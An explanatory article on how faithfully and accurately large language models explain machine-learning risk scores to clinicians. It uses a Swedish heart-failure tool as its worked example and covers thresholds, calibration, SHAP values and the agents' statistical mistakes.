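# How accurately large language models explain machine-learning risk scores to clinicians

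## Risk scores and the tools that explain them in words

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, return to the emergency department or need a ward bed. The model takes values from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, and computes a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability of the event. Many electronic record systems can run such a model and show the score on the emergency department's tracking board, according to *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*. Researchers have begun to combine the prediction model with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to make an explanation tool that describes the score to clinicians in ordinary sentences.

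A doctor may see a predicted one-year risk of death of 0.10 for an 86-year-old man in hospital with his first diagnosis of heart failure. The doctor can't tell from the number alone how far to trust it or which parts of the record produced it. It may seem low, because the man walks with an aid and his blood oxygen saturation is 85%, compared with 96% for the typical patient with his condition. Something reassuring elsewhere in the record may have lowered the score, or the model may be wrong about him.

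In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) invented ten patient records to try out an explanation tool in Gothenburg, Sweden. Their prediction model estimates the risk of death within a year of a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure, and GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, explains the estimate. Unusually, they also published the prompts and much of the output for one of the invented patients, a man, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

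### Thresholds, errors and calibration

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody must set a decision threshold. Patients whose score is at or above the threshold are labelled "high risk", and everyone else is labelled "low risk". In CAP, high-risk patients become candidates for a home care programme instead of further hospital admissions, because the team assumes that people near the end of life are better off at home. If the label is wrong, a patient who would have lived may lose hospital treatment too early, or a dying patient may spend their last months on wards.

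At the end of the year, every patient falls into one of four groups. Yu and colleagues tested their model on 6,005 patients, of whom 1,305 died within the year. The table shows how many of these patients fall into each group at two possible thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (high risk, died) | 1,213 | 1,022 |
| False positives (high risk, survived) | 2,631 | 1,515 |
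| True negatives (low risk, survived) | 2,069 | 3,185 |
| False negatives (low risk, died) | 92 | 283 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 78% |
| Deaths among high-risk patients | 32% | 40% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model labels high risk. At a threshold of 0.10, the model labels 1,213 of the 1,305 patients who died as high risk, a sensitivity of 93%. Because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who died, it does not by itself give the chance that a particular label is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.20 prevents false alarms for 1,116 survivors but misses 191 more deaths. Whether that is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which data about the model cannot determine.

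Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold should be chosen for medical reasons rather than by statistical optimisation. (The Lancet Digital Health published their guidance in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.) Their example is surgery for ovarian tumours. Performing aggressive surgery on every woman whose risk of cancer is 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer. In general, a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives per true positive.

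Yu and colleagues set CAP's threshold the other way, by choosing the value that maximised the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of high-risk patients who died (the last two rows of the table). That value was 0.25, which implies an exchange rate of three false positives per true positive. The team did not ask clinicians to choose a rate, though they might have picked the same one. It did ask them to weight each kind of error, and used those weights in a separate cost analysis. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. The correct probabilities do not reliably give the best F1, and F1 neither measures purely statistical performance nor properly weighs the consequences of errors. The main text of the CAP paper gives the threshold as 0.25 but the prompts give it as 0.24, possibly because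 the prompts describe a reduced version of the model.

Whether to trust a score depends partly on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the share of similar patients who have the event. If the model is well calibrated at 0.10, about ten of every 100 patients with that score die within the year. Calibration is a property of groups, so whether the man lives or dies can't prove that the 0.10 was right.

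A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dividing every score by 100 would not change the AUROC, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but it would lower the 86-year-old's predicted risk to 0.001. The Brier score does depend on the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Because it reflects both ranking and calibration, a good Brier score does not by itself establish good calibration.

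### What moved the score: SHAP values

The doctor also needs to know where the 0.10 came from. Modern prediction models are often too complex to read directly. CAP uses XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case each up to eight questions deep. A person can follow one of these trees, but CAP has 500, which is too many to follow.

The most common remedy is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. A SHAP value is a number saying how far one input moved one patient's prediction up or down from the average. The defining formula is a plain sum:

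f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the patient, φ₀ is the average output over all patients, and each other term is the contribution of one of the M inputs. The contributions must add up exactly to the difference between this patient's output and the average, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

For models that predict a yes-or-no event, the sum usually runs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because log-odds can be added without ever producing a probability above 1. Suppose the average risk is 22%. That is log-odds of −1.27. For some patient, age contributes +0.5, oxygen saturation +0.4 and albumin (a blood protein that tends to run low in the seriously ill) −0.3. The total is −1.27 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.67, which converts back to a risk of about 34%. (Strictly, φ₀ is the average of the log-odds, which differs a little from the log-odds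 of the average risk. The toy example ignores this.)

Log-odds are hard to put into words. A contribution of +0.5 raises a risk of 22% to about 32%, but raises a risk of 1% to only 1.6%. So a sentence like "age added ten percentage points" is correct only for a particular starting risk, and "age contributed 0.5" means nothing to most clinicians.

Where does the +0.5 come from? Inputs can interact, so the effect of learning a patient's age depends on what one already knows. The SHAP value averages over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. In symbols,

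φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out input i, and v(S) is the output one would expect on knowing only the inputs in S. The toy patient shows the procedure. Say that knowing her age alone moves the expected log-odds from −1.27 to −0.87, knowing her oxygen saturation alone moves it to −0.97, and knowing both moves it to −0.37. If age comes first, it gets +0.4 and oxygen gets the remaining +0.5. If oxygen comes first, it gets +0.3 and age gets +0.6. The averages are +0.5 for age and +0.4 for oxygen. Albumin, in this example, subtracts 0.3 wherever it comes.

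Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only contributions that add up correctly and satisfy two further conditions. An absent input gets zero, and an input that matters more in a changed model never gets a smaller value. The proof makes SHAP look more objective than it is, because it takes the function v as given and someone still has to decide what "not knowing" the oxygen saturation means. They can average over all patients, or only over patients who resemble this one in the inputs already known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem and stresses that it leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the result.

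The difference matters most when inputs overlap, as they constantly do in hospital data. CAP's full model uses both creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and the kidneys' estimated filtration rate, which is calculated from creatinine. How much credit each input gets depends partly on chance during training. The triage study *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework* warns that credit can shift between correlated inputs from one patient to the next, or when developers retrain the model. It adds that a SHAP value describes the model and is not evidence that the input causes the outcome. Even so, SHAP values are the closest thing most studies of explanation tools have to a reference for checking whether an explanation is correct.

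### Three things "accurate" can mean

Suppose a language model writes that the toy patient's "risk is above average mainly because her oxygen saturation is only 89%," and her record does show 89%. Is the model's sentence accurate?

The explanation is factually accurate, because it agrees with the patient's record and the numbers supplied. It is also clinically valid, because it agrees with medical knowledge and a clinician could act on it, since low oxygen is a bad sign in heart failure and worth treating. A cardiologist who read it next to the chart would find nothing to object to. But it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation gives the reasons that moved the prediction model, in the right direction and order. For this patient, age (+0.5) moved the model more than oxygen did (+0.4).

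A tool can also describe its model correctly and still give clinically wrong advice. Among the heart failure patients in Gothenburg and its region, 12% of those who survived the year had a diagnosis of obesity, against 8.1% of those who died. This is probably partly because severe illness makes people lose weight. If the model has learned that pattern, "obesity lowered this patient's predicted risk" is faithful to the model. A reader who took it as a reason to recommend weight gain would be making a medical mistake, and a tool that wrote out that recommendation would fail on clinical validity.

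Each property takes different information or expertise to check. Anyone with the patient's chart can check the facts, but judging clinical validity takes a clinician. Checking faithfulness requires the SHAP values or some other access to the prediction model, and medical experience can't substitute for that. If doctors in a study rate the "accuracy" of explanations without being shown what drove the model's scores, their ratings cannot cover faithfulness.

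Some developers measure these properties separately. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanation, compared plain SHAP output with narratives from a language model over 30 repeated runs. The SHAP output added up perfectly, as it must, but scored only 0.270 for "sensemaking", against 0.793 for the narratives. The narratives also scored 0.942 on a measure of how much of the total SHAP contribution they covered, so text can be readable without losing the model's reasons. The gap in sensemaking scores suggests why developers don't just print the raw SHAP list.

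### From numbers to text

Most explanation tools are built the same way. The prediction model computes a score from the structured record. A program then puts that score, some of the patient's data and perhaps other figures into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. From the prompt, the language model writes an explanation for the clinician.

The language model does not run the prediction model's 500 trees or look inside them, and in most designs it cannot retrieve a number that the developers left out of its prompt. It can report only what the prompt contains about a particular prediction, or what can be calculated from that. Any other detail it gives about the prediction is a guess, and the general medical knowledge it has from training makes these guesses sound plausible.

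The main design decision is what to put in the prompt. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model to predict which psychiatric patients would return within 30 days, using data from 42,464 emergency visits at an academic hospital in the southern United States. To explain the predictions, they gave the language model SHAP values, statistics about the whole patient population and the individual patient's details. The language model therefore does not have to invent reasons for a high risk score, though it could still copy them incorrectly.

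In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the first day's data on intensive care patients and a predicted probability of death, and asked for an explanation. The prompt contained no SHAP values. The researchers then compared the factors in the text with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. Two lists of three that share one item overlap by 0.2. The average over 14 cases was 0.171, and in half the cases the text named none of the top three inputs.

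The same explanations matched the direction of the model's prediction 93% of the time and scored 0.671 out of 1 for plausibility. They usually described a high-risk patient as high-risk and gave reasonable medical reasons, but mostly missed the factors behind the model's prediction. When the researchers split the task into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines, the score for references to guidelines rose from 0.143 to 0.762, but overlap with the SHAP values fell to 0.077.

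Fourteen cases is a very small sample, the scoring was automatic, and matching phrases in a narrative to columns in a dataset takes some judgement. Llama 3.2 is also a weak model by present standards. A stronger one would probably guess better, since the inputs that drive a mortality model are often the ones a textbook would name. But guessing well on typical patients is of limited use, because doctors most want an explanation when a patient's score looks odd.

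In an experiment in Taiwan, reported in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive care admissions from three kinds of input: patient data alone, patient data plus the predicted risk, and both plus SHAP values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the reports for clinical quality on a 100-point scale. The team had already checked on other reports that its grades tracked those of human raters. Adding the risk and the SHAP values raised the average grade from 68.4 to 69.8 with a simple prompt, from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed one, and from 88.6 to 89.8 in a five-turn conversation.

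Those gains are probably small because the scale hardly measures what SHAP values are for, not because SHAP values hardly matter. The reports that scored 88.6 came from prompts with no risk score in them, so a report can earn a high grade for good clinical writing without having any connection to the prediction it is meant to explain.

### The heart failure tool

CAP sits somewhere between these designs. Its prompts are long and full of numbers, and the numbers mostly concern how often the model errs.

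The data come from Region Västra Götaland in western Sweden. Yu and colleagues started with 34,139 adults who received a first heart failure diagnosis in hospital between 2017 and 2023. They excluded 735 with missing information and 3,383 who died before leaving hospital, which left 30,021. The median age was 79, and 22% died within a year of discharge. *Cost-aware prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2026), a journal abstract on the same project, repeats these figures and gives the region's population as 1.8 million.

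The team collected 75 variables per patient, discarded those missing in more than 80% of patients, and trained four types of model on 24,016 people, keeping the other 6,005 for testing. XGBoost performed best, with an AUROC of 0.804 (95% confidence interval 0.792 to 0.816) and a Brier score of 0.135. Predicting the average risk for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.17. The team also plotted predicted against observed risk and judged the calibration good.

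The best model only slightly outperformed logistic regression, a method from classical statistics that reached an AUROC of 0.786 and a Brier score of 0.139. Logistic regression is a weighted sum in log-odds, so one can read each input's contribution from the weights, as Lundberg and Lee show for linear models. Part of the need for an explanation tool therefore comes from choosing a model that is slightly better but much harder to interpret.

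For the explanations, the team cut the patient record to 20 variables, mainly because realistic invented patients are hard to make. Age, sex and body mass index were included from the start, and the other 17 were the variables with the largest average SHAP values. A model retrained on these 20 did almost as well as the original (AUROC 0.802).

Yu and colleagues then wrote four prompts for GPT-4.1, each to answer one clinical question. They call each prompt in CAP an agent, although the word normally suggests a program that acts by itself and uses tools. "CIP" in the table stands for clinical impact projection, the team's name for curves that show how losses in the patient's quality of life and costs to the health service change with the threshold.

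| Agent | Question | What the prompt contains besides the patient's 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| I | How certain is the risk prediction? | A description of the prediction model, the score, the threshold, and counts of the four outcomes at thresholds near 0.24 and near the patient's score |
| II | How do I interpret the CIP cost curves? | Agent I's reply, the meaning and weights of the costs, and the make-up of the costs near the patient's score |
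| III | How can prediction uncertainty be reduced? | Agent I's reply |
| IV | How can future risks be mitigated? | Agent II's reply |

A fifth prompt condenses the replies into a summary and recommends home care or standard hospital care. Because the agents are chained, a mistake by agent I can affect the replies of agents II and III and, through agent II, agent IV's advice. A clinician on the team later rated agent I's replies highest and agent IV's lowest.

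The prompts also don't distinguish measured values from filled-in ones. Eight of the ten invented patients, including the 86-year-old, have a body mass index of 26.5. That is the median of the whole cohort, which the software fills in when nobody recorded a value, as happened for 55% of the real patients. The paper's table of invented patients marks the filled-in values in grey, but the prompts give GPT-4.1 no indication that 26.5 may be a placeholder. The table also lists the 86-year-old's risk as 0.010, while all the prompts use 0.1.

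The prompts leave out SHAP values, which the team used only to choose the variables. The paper lists eleven kinds of context that the agents receive between them, from the patient's profile to each other's replies, and SHAP values are not included. Yet Yu and colleagues organise their discussion around three questions, the first of which is why the model makes a positive or negative prediction, and agent II's output includes a field for the patient's main risk factors. GPT-4.1 has to fill that field from the patient's profile and general medical knowledge.

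For the 86-year-old, agent I lists his low oxygen, weak kidneys and frailty as bad signs, then suggests that the score is low "possibly due to preserved albumin and hemodynamic stability". This is a reasonable guess, because his albumin of 37 g/L is in the normal range and albumin has the fourth-largest average SHAP value in the full model. But an average over thousands of patients doesn't show how albumin affected this man's score, and the paper gives no SHAP values for him.

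## Explaining how certain a prediction is

Agent I's output has to show the doctor how much to trust the 0.10. For the 86-year-old, its entry under possible concerns begins "No concerns". Whether that is right depends on what the doctor means by "certain".

The doctor may want to know how often patients with this score die. The answer is a death rate, the share of test patients scoring about 0.10 who died within the year. The doctor may also ask how precise that rate is. A confidence interval shows this, and it is wider for a rate from 30 patients than for the same rate from 3,000. Or the doctor may doubt that the score suits this man at all, because parts of his record are missing or he is unlike the patients the model was trained on. No single standard number covers that doubt, but a tool could list the missing inputs, report how much the score changes when they take low or high values,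 and show how far his measured values lie from those of other patients.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, if half the patients with a given score die in a very large test group, doctors know the death rate almost exactly but still can't say whether the next patient with that score will live.

### The certainty statement for the 86-year-old

Agent I fills in a form with the kind of error that could affect the patient (false positive or false negative), the likelihood of that error (high, moderate or low), a rationale and any concerns. For the 86-year-old, it chose a false negative with low likelihood. Its rationale was that, at a threshold of 0.10, the model has a sensitivity of 92.9% (1,213 of 1,305) and a false negative rate of 7.1% (92 of 1,305).

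Both fractions match the counts in the prompt, so this part of the statement is accurate. But 1,305 is the number of test patients who died, so the 7.1% is the share of those deaths that came from patients scoring below 0.10, not the chance that a patient scoring 0.10 will die. The doctor could use it only if they already knew that the man was going to die.

The man's label is "low risk", so it is a false negative if he dies within the year. The counts in the prompt are enough to estimate the likelihood of that. Of the patients who died, 1,230 scored at least 0.09 and 1,202 scored at least 0.11, so 28 scored in between. Of the survivors, 2,779 scored at least 0.09 and 2,472 scored at least 0.11, so 307 scored in between. This means 28 of the 335 patients with scores close to his died, or 8.4% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 12%). The model's figure of 10% is inside that interval, so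 the score looks about right for patients with similar scores.

Splitting the band in two shows why the interval matters. Among patients with scores between 0.09 and 0.10, 17 of 165 died (10.3%), compared with 11 of 170 (6.5%) among those with scores between 0.10 and 0.11. The real death rate presumably doesn't fall as the score rises, so the difference is probably due to chance in small groups.

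Several percentages that sound alike come out of the same counts:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 92 of 1,305 | 7.1% | Share of deaths with a score below 0.10 |
| 365 of 1,305 | 28% | Share of deaths with a score below 0.24 |
| 92 of 2,161 | 4.3% | Share of patients scoring below 0.10 who died |
| 28 of 335 | 8.4% | Share of patients scoring from 0.09 up to 0.11 who died |

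Agent I also relied on the wrong threshold. CAP labels patients as high risk at 0.24, and Agent I counted 365 deaths among patients who scored below that. The rule that labelled this man therefore misses 28% of deaths, not 7.1%. Agent I also described his score as "distinctly below both thresholds", but his score is 0.10, so a threshold of 0.10 would have made him high risk.

It then treats the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 as evidence that the model has not underestimated his risk. The gap only shows how far the score would have to rise before the label changed. If his score is wrong, perhaps because his oxygen level is so unusual, the gap is wrong by the same amount.

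Some of this comes from the prompt, where the question about the label's reliability refers to "performance across neighboring thresholds". Performance at a threshold usually means sensitivity and related measures. The form has no field for a death rate, an interval or missing data. GPT-4.1 would have had to subtract one row of counts from another, without being told to, to get 28 of 335. A program could do that subtraction and put the result in the prompt.

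CAP's screen shows the doctor a short version of the explanation, which describes the model as "highly reliable" in assigning this man a low risk. It leaves out the fractions, so a doctor who reads only the screen cannot repeat the calculation. The prompt for the summary at the top of the screen forbids altering any information, but the summary calls the man's profile "reassuring", whereas agent I called it "frail". The clinician on the team who reviewed agent I's replies gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy.

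### When the confusion changes a decision

The mistake does little harm for the 86-year-old, because 7.1% happens to be close to 8.4%. The two percentages also happen to be close at a higher score. About 22% of deaths fall below a score of 0.20, and 24% of the patients scoring between 0.20 and 0.21 died. Someone who spot-checked CAP's explanations might conclude that the two percentages mean the same thing.

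They diverge when the model is used on patients with a different death rate. In Gothenburg, 7.1% of the patients who died and 44% of those who survived scored below 0.10, and 4.3% of these low scorers died. If the 7.1% and 44% also held on a palliative ward where 700 of 1,000 patients die within the year, about 50 patients who die and 132 who survive would score below 0.10, so 27% of the low scorers would die.

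Agent I could cite the same 92.9% and 7.1% in both places, because sensitivity does not depend on how many patients die. A ward doctor might offer home care when a patient's risk is 24% or more. If that doctor mistook 7.1% for the patient's risk, they would withhold home care from a group whose risk is actually 27%.

A ward with 70% mortality is an extreme case, but models do become less accurate when they are used in a new place. SWEDEHEART-AI is a neural network that Swedish researchers trained to predict death within a year of a heart attack. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (2025) reports a test of it on 2,758 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. About 17% of them died, less than half the rate the network had predicted. CAP's 335 comparison patients come from the same region and years as the patients the model was trained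 on, so the 8.4% figure may not hold outside western Sweden.

How precisely a death rate is known can matter as much as the rate itself. Another of the invented patients, a man of 85, has a score of 0.208, which is also labelled "low risk". Of the 92 test patients who scored between 0.20 and 0.21, 22 died. Their death rate was therefore 24%, with an interval from about 16% to 34%, and the threshold of 0.24 is in the middle of that interval. An honest statement of certainty would tell the doctor that these counts can't show whether the man's risk is above or below the threshold.

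### Missing data and a misplaced decimal

CAP's prompts do not mark which values were filled in with medians, but this hardly matters for the 86-year-old. Of his values, only body mass index equals the cohort's median, and neither agent I nor agent II mentions it.

Filling in a missing measurement with an unmarked median could matter a good deal for NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain. NT-proBNP has the seventh-largest average SHAP value in the full model, and 42% of the real patients had no measurement of it. Three of the ten invented patients have the same value, 4,142 ng/L. This is close to the cohort's median of 4,169, so it is probably the training group's median, filled in by the software.

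The upper limit of normal is 400 ng/L. The median comes from people with heart failure, so a patient who never had the test appears in the prompt with a result of 4,142, about ten times that limit. GPT-4.1 called the 86-year-old's 2,424 "elevated", so it would probably describe 4,142 the same way, and the doctor would read about an abnormal result from a test that nobody had done. Yu and colleagues published only the 86-year-old's prompts, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

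The filled-in value also hides how uncertain the score is. A quarter of the measured patients had an NT-proBNP below 1,870, and a quarter were above 8,843. Running the prediction model with each of these values would show the doctor how much the score depends on the missing test. CAP produces a single score, which looks the same whether the 4,142 was measured in a laboratory or filled in by the software.

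A patient's record can be complete and still be unusual. The 86-year-old's oxygen saturation is 85%, while half of the cohort lies between 94% and 97%. The dataset averages repeated measurements over the hospital stay, so a real patient with this value would have been short of oxygen for most of the stay. Most of the 335 people with similar scores presumably got them for other reasons. The 8.4% rate is correct for his score, but his own risk may be higher, and the prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell.

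The patient's score is 0.010 in the paper's table but 0.1 in the prompts. If 0.010 is correct, agent I received counts for the wrong part of the scale. Of the 1,208 test patients who scored below 0.05, 26 (2.2%) died, about a quarter of the death rate among patients who scored near 0.10.

The prompts are more likely to be right, because a score of 0.010 would make this man the lowest-risk of the ten patients, below a 70-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 95% and an NT-proBNP of only 252, who scores 0.025. Only someone who can run the model can confirm this. The label is "low risk" either way, so the final recommendation for standard hospital care would probably not change.

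A doctor who sees only the text cannot notice such a slip. The agents' replies agree with each other because they all work from the same 0.1. They would agree just as much if the decimal point were in the wrong place, so their agreement does not confirm the figure, even though it may appear to.

### Can language models tell when evidence is missing?

Marking the filled-in values would help only if the marks affected the language model's output. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar for diagnoses rather than risk scores in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*. They took clinical notes from a Boston hospital and, in half of them, hid some of the evidence that official diagnostic criteria require. A model had to name the disease, decide whether the note contained enough evidence for a confident diagnosis and, if not, explain what was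 missing.

Four open models with 70 billion parameters did very badly at first. The best of them recognised 5.7% of the incomplete notes. On average, the models scored 0.017 for explaining the uncertainty, correctly explaining fewer than two gaps in a hundred. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a note pointed to acute liver failure but lacked evidence that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis. Llama 3.1 diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis instead and marked the information as sufficient.

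The team then trained the four models further (fine-tuning) on about 17,000 notes annotated against the diagnostic criteria. The resulting models, called ConfiDx, recognised 59% to 66% of the incomplete notes, and their scores for explaining the gaps rose to between 0.214 and 0.245. That is a large gain, but at least three-quarters of the gaps remained unexplained. On diseases absent from the training notes, the scores were between 0.142 and 0.187.

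The original models scored near zero partly because they got only about one diagnosis in five right, and a model with the wrong diagnosis will check the wrong criteria. When the team supplied the correct diagnosis and its criteria for 20 published case reports, untrained models of the same size averaged 40% in judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, scored between 45% and 65%, and ConfiDx scored between 80% and 90%.

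The test used only twenty reports, and today's models are much stronger than the five it tested. This kind of error is still relevant to CAP, because the models tended to treat a note as containing all the information they needed. Every field in CAP's prompts holds a number, so even a model without that tendency would find nothing missing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested ConfiDx with clinicians on 200 cases of diseases it had not been trained on. The clinicians gave a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and produced its own assessment, and the clinicians then reconsidered. The clinicians working alone did better than ConfiDx on every part of the task. With ConfiDx's help, specialists in liver disease and emergency medicine did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

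The last result is surprising, because when ConfiDx disagreed with a specialist's first diagnosis, that diagnosis was usually wrong. ConfiDx agreed with 158 first diagnoses, 10 of them wrong, and disagreed with 42, 28 of them wrong. A specialist who rechecked only those 42 cases would have caught most of the errors. The gains in handling uncertainty call for some caution. No group of clinicians took a second look without ConfiDx, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. The study also hid evidence by a fixed procedure, which favours a model trained on notes prepared in the same way.

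### Risks that language models state themselves

CAP's agents are given the risk of death, so they don't have to estimate it. But agent I has to turn numbers into "high", "moderate" or "low", and the prompt doesn't define the cutoffs. An 8.4% chance of dying within a year may be low for an 86-year-old man with heart failure, but many people wouldn't call an 8.4% chance of dying in a routine operation low.

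Language models are not good at translating probabilities into words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that they mostly put probability words in the same order as people do, but do not match people's calibration. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models describing predictions in words were generally consistent but miscalibrated, and did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. A doctor could easily mistake consistency for reliability, for example when a tool always calls 8% "low". The study also concluded that supplying better statistics does not by itself fix the problem. Giving agent I the correct 8.4% would therefore not guarantee a suitable word, so the doctor should see the number as well.

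Language models do worse when asked to estimate the risk itself. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant the records of 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan with bleeding in the brain and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. It ranked the patients fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.861 and 0.874 depending on the prompt. An XGBoost model using the same 18 inputs reached 0.913.

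Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis, but their published error rates show that the language model's probabilities were far too high. With the plainest prompt, the model gave about 237 patients a risk of 50% or more. If those risks had been right, at least 118 of these patients would have died. Only 83 did, out of 86 deaths in the whole group.

A second prompt added examples from the training data, all of them patients who had died. With this prompt, the number of patients with a stated risk of 50% or more rose to about 301, even though the patients were the same.

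The best cut-offs show the same distortion. The best cut-off is the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors labelled low risk). For a calibrated model, it lies near the overall death rate, here 19.7%. It was 16% for XGBoost and between 74% and 88% for the language model. If a doctor read "70% risk of death" in the language model's output, the best cut-off would still label that patient low risk.

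*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, which used data on sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia, describes a different distortion with the same remedy. The language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. The researchers then recalibrated them, using patients with known outcomes to learn how to adjust each raw probability. Afterwards, the Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models. However, Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve, squeezed the probabilities into such a narrow range that they became less useful for decisions in two of the three datasets.

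Part of the difficulty is that a medical record contains what happened to the patient but never the patient's true risk, as *TRIAGE* (2026) points out. Training a model to write the outcome as a number would teach it to answer only 0 or 1. *TRIAGE* instead takes the risk from the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the possible answers. It cites a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which such internal probabilities separated patients better than the numbers the models wrote out.

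There is less evidence on calibration than on ranking. *CURA* (2026), which proposes a training method for better-calibrated clinical models, notes that the great majority of earlier studies paid little attention to calibration. Studies of conventional models often neglect it too. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, surveys across medicine have repeatedly found that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

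### Should the agent relabel the patient?

Agent I's form has one field for the patient's label based on the score and the threshold, and another for the "predicted label after analysis", which agent I may change. For the 86-year-old, both labels are "Low Risk". The prompt contains no criteria for changing the label.

There are reasons to allow it. GPT-4.1 has medical knowledge that a model trained on 24,016 patients from one region may lack, and a second opinion could help in cases like that of a man with an oxygen saturation of 85% and a score of 0.10. Combining two imperfect predictors can also give better predictions than using either alone.

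But agent I receives only the 20 variables that the reduced prediction model uses, and no clinical notes or examination findings. It would be overruling a model trained on outcomes without knowing anything more about the patient. In the Taiwanese study, the language model was worse than XGBoost at this task, and with the simplest prompt it gave about 44% of the survivors a risk of 50% or more. An agent with that tendency would move many patients who would survive into the high-risk group, which in CAP means home care instead of hospital. GPT-4.1 may not have this tendency, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

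If the label were changed, the rest of the explanation would also no longer apply, because the sensitivity of 92.9%, the death rate of 8.4% and the cost curves all describe patients sorted by score and threshold. Nobody knows how often labels revised by GPT-4.1 are wrong, and the ten invented patients can't be used to measure this because they have no outcomes.

Yu and colleagues seem undecided about whether the tool should revise the model's label. They request a revised label in their form, but their checklist of faults in the tool's replies includes advice to distrust, overrule or reclassify. They also write that clinicians must stay free to override the model, and that the explanations can help them see which predictions need a closer look. Helping clinicians find those predictions is a better job for agent I than revising labels. It could leave the label alone and report that this man's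 oxygen is far below that of almost everyone in the data, that his body mass index is a placeholder, and that about one in twelve patients with his score died within the year. A doctor who has examined him can then decide whether "low risk" is believable.

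## Explaining which factors raised or lowered the risk

A doctor deciding whether "low risk" is believable also wants to know what made the 86-year-old's score so low. If the reason is in his record, the doctor can check that it is real and current. Developers can put the patient's SHAP values in the prompt, so the language model only has to turn a table of numbers into sentences. Or they can have the model infer the reasons from the record and the score, as in CAP.

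### Reasons inferred from the record

Agent I described the man's low score as "possibly due to preserved albumin". Agent II, which receives that reply, then listed albumin, stable vital signs and the absence of cancer as factors that moderate the risk, without any hedge.

Nobody can properly check agent II's list without SHAP values for this man, but a rough check is possible because Yu and colleagues report typical input values for patients who survived the year and for those who died. SHAP values measure each input's effect relative to the average patient in the data, so an input probably lowered the man's score if his value is on the survivors' side of that average.

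| Input | His value | Median, survived | Median, died | Effect on risk, according to agent II | Effect the medians suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 86 | 78 | 85 | Raised | Raised |
| Oxygen saturation | 85% | 96% | 95% | Raised | Raised |
| Kidney filtration rate | 52 | 59 | 50 | Raised | Raised |
| Charlson index | 2 | 2 | 4 | Raised | Lowered |
| NT-proBNP | 2,424 | 3,634 | 6,917 | Raised | Lowered |
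| Systolic blood pressure | 161 | 132 | 129 | Raised | Lowered |
| Albumin | 37 | 33 | 31 | Lowered | Lowered |
| Haemoglobin | 145 | 125 | 118 | Not mentioned | Lowered |

Three of agent II's seven directions look wrong. The most important error is probably the one for the Charlson index, which adds up a patient's serious illnesses and has the second-largest average SHAP value in the full model, after age. Agent II lists the man's score of 2 as a reason for concern, but that score is low for this group and may have lowered his risk more than albumin did.

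The NT-proBNP row shows how this happens. A result of 2,424 is six times the laboratory's upper limit, so any doctor would call it high. But the prediction model was trained only on people in hospital with heart failure, and most of them have higher values. The result is fairly good compared with theirs, and only that comparison helps to explain the score.

Group medians can't prove how the model's 500 trees used one man's inputs. The blood pressure row is the weakest evidence, because the two medians are only 3 mmHg apart and his pressure is far above both.

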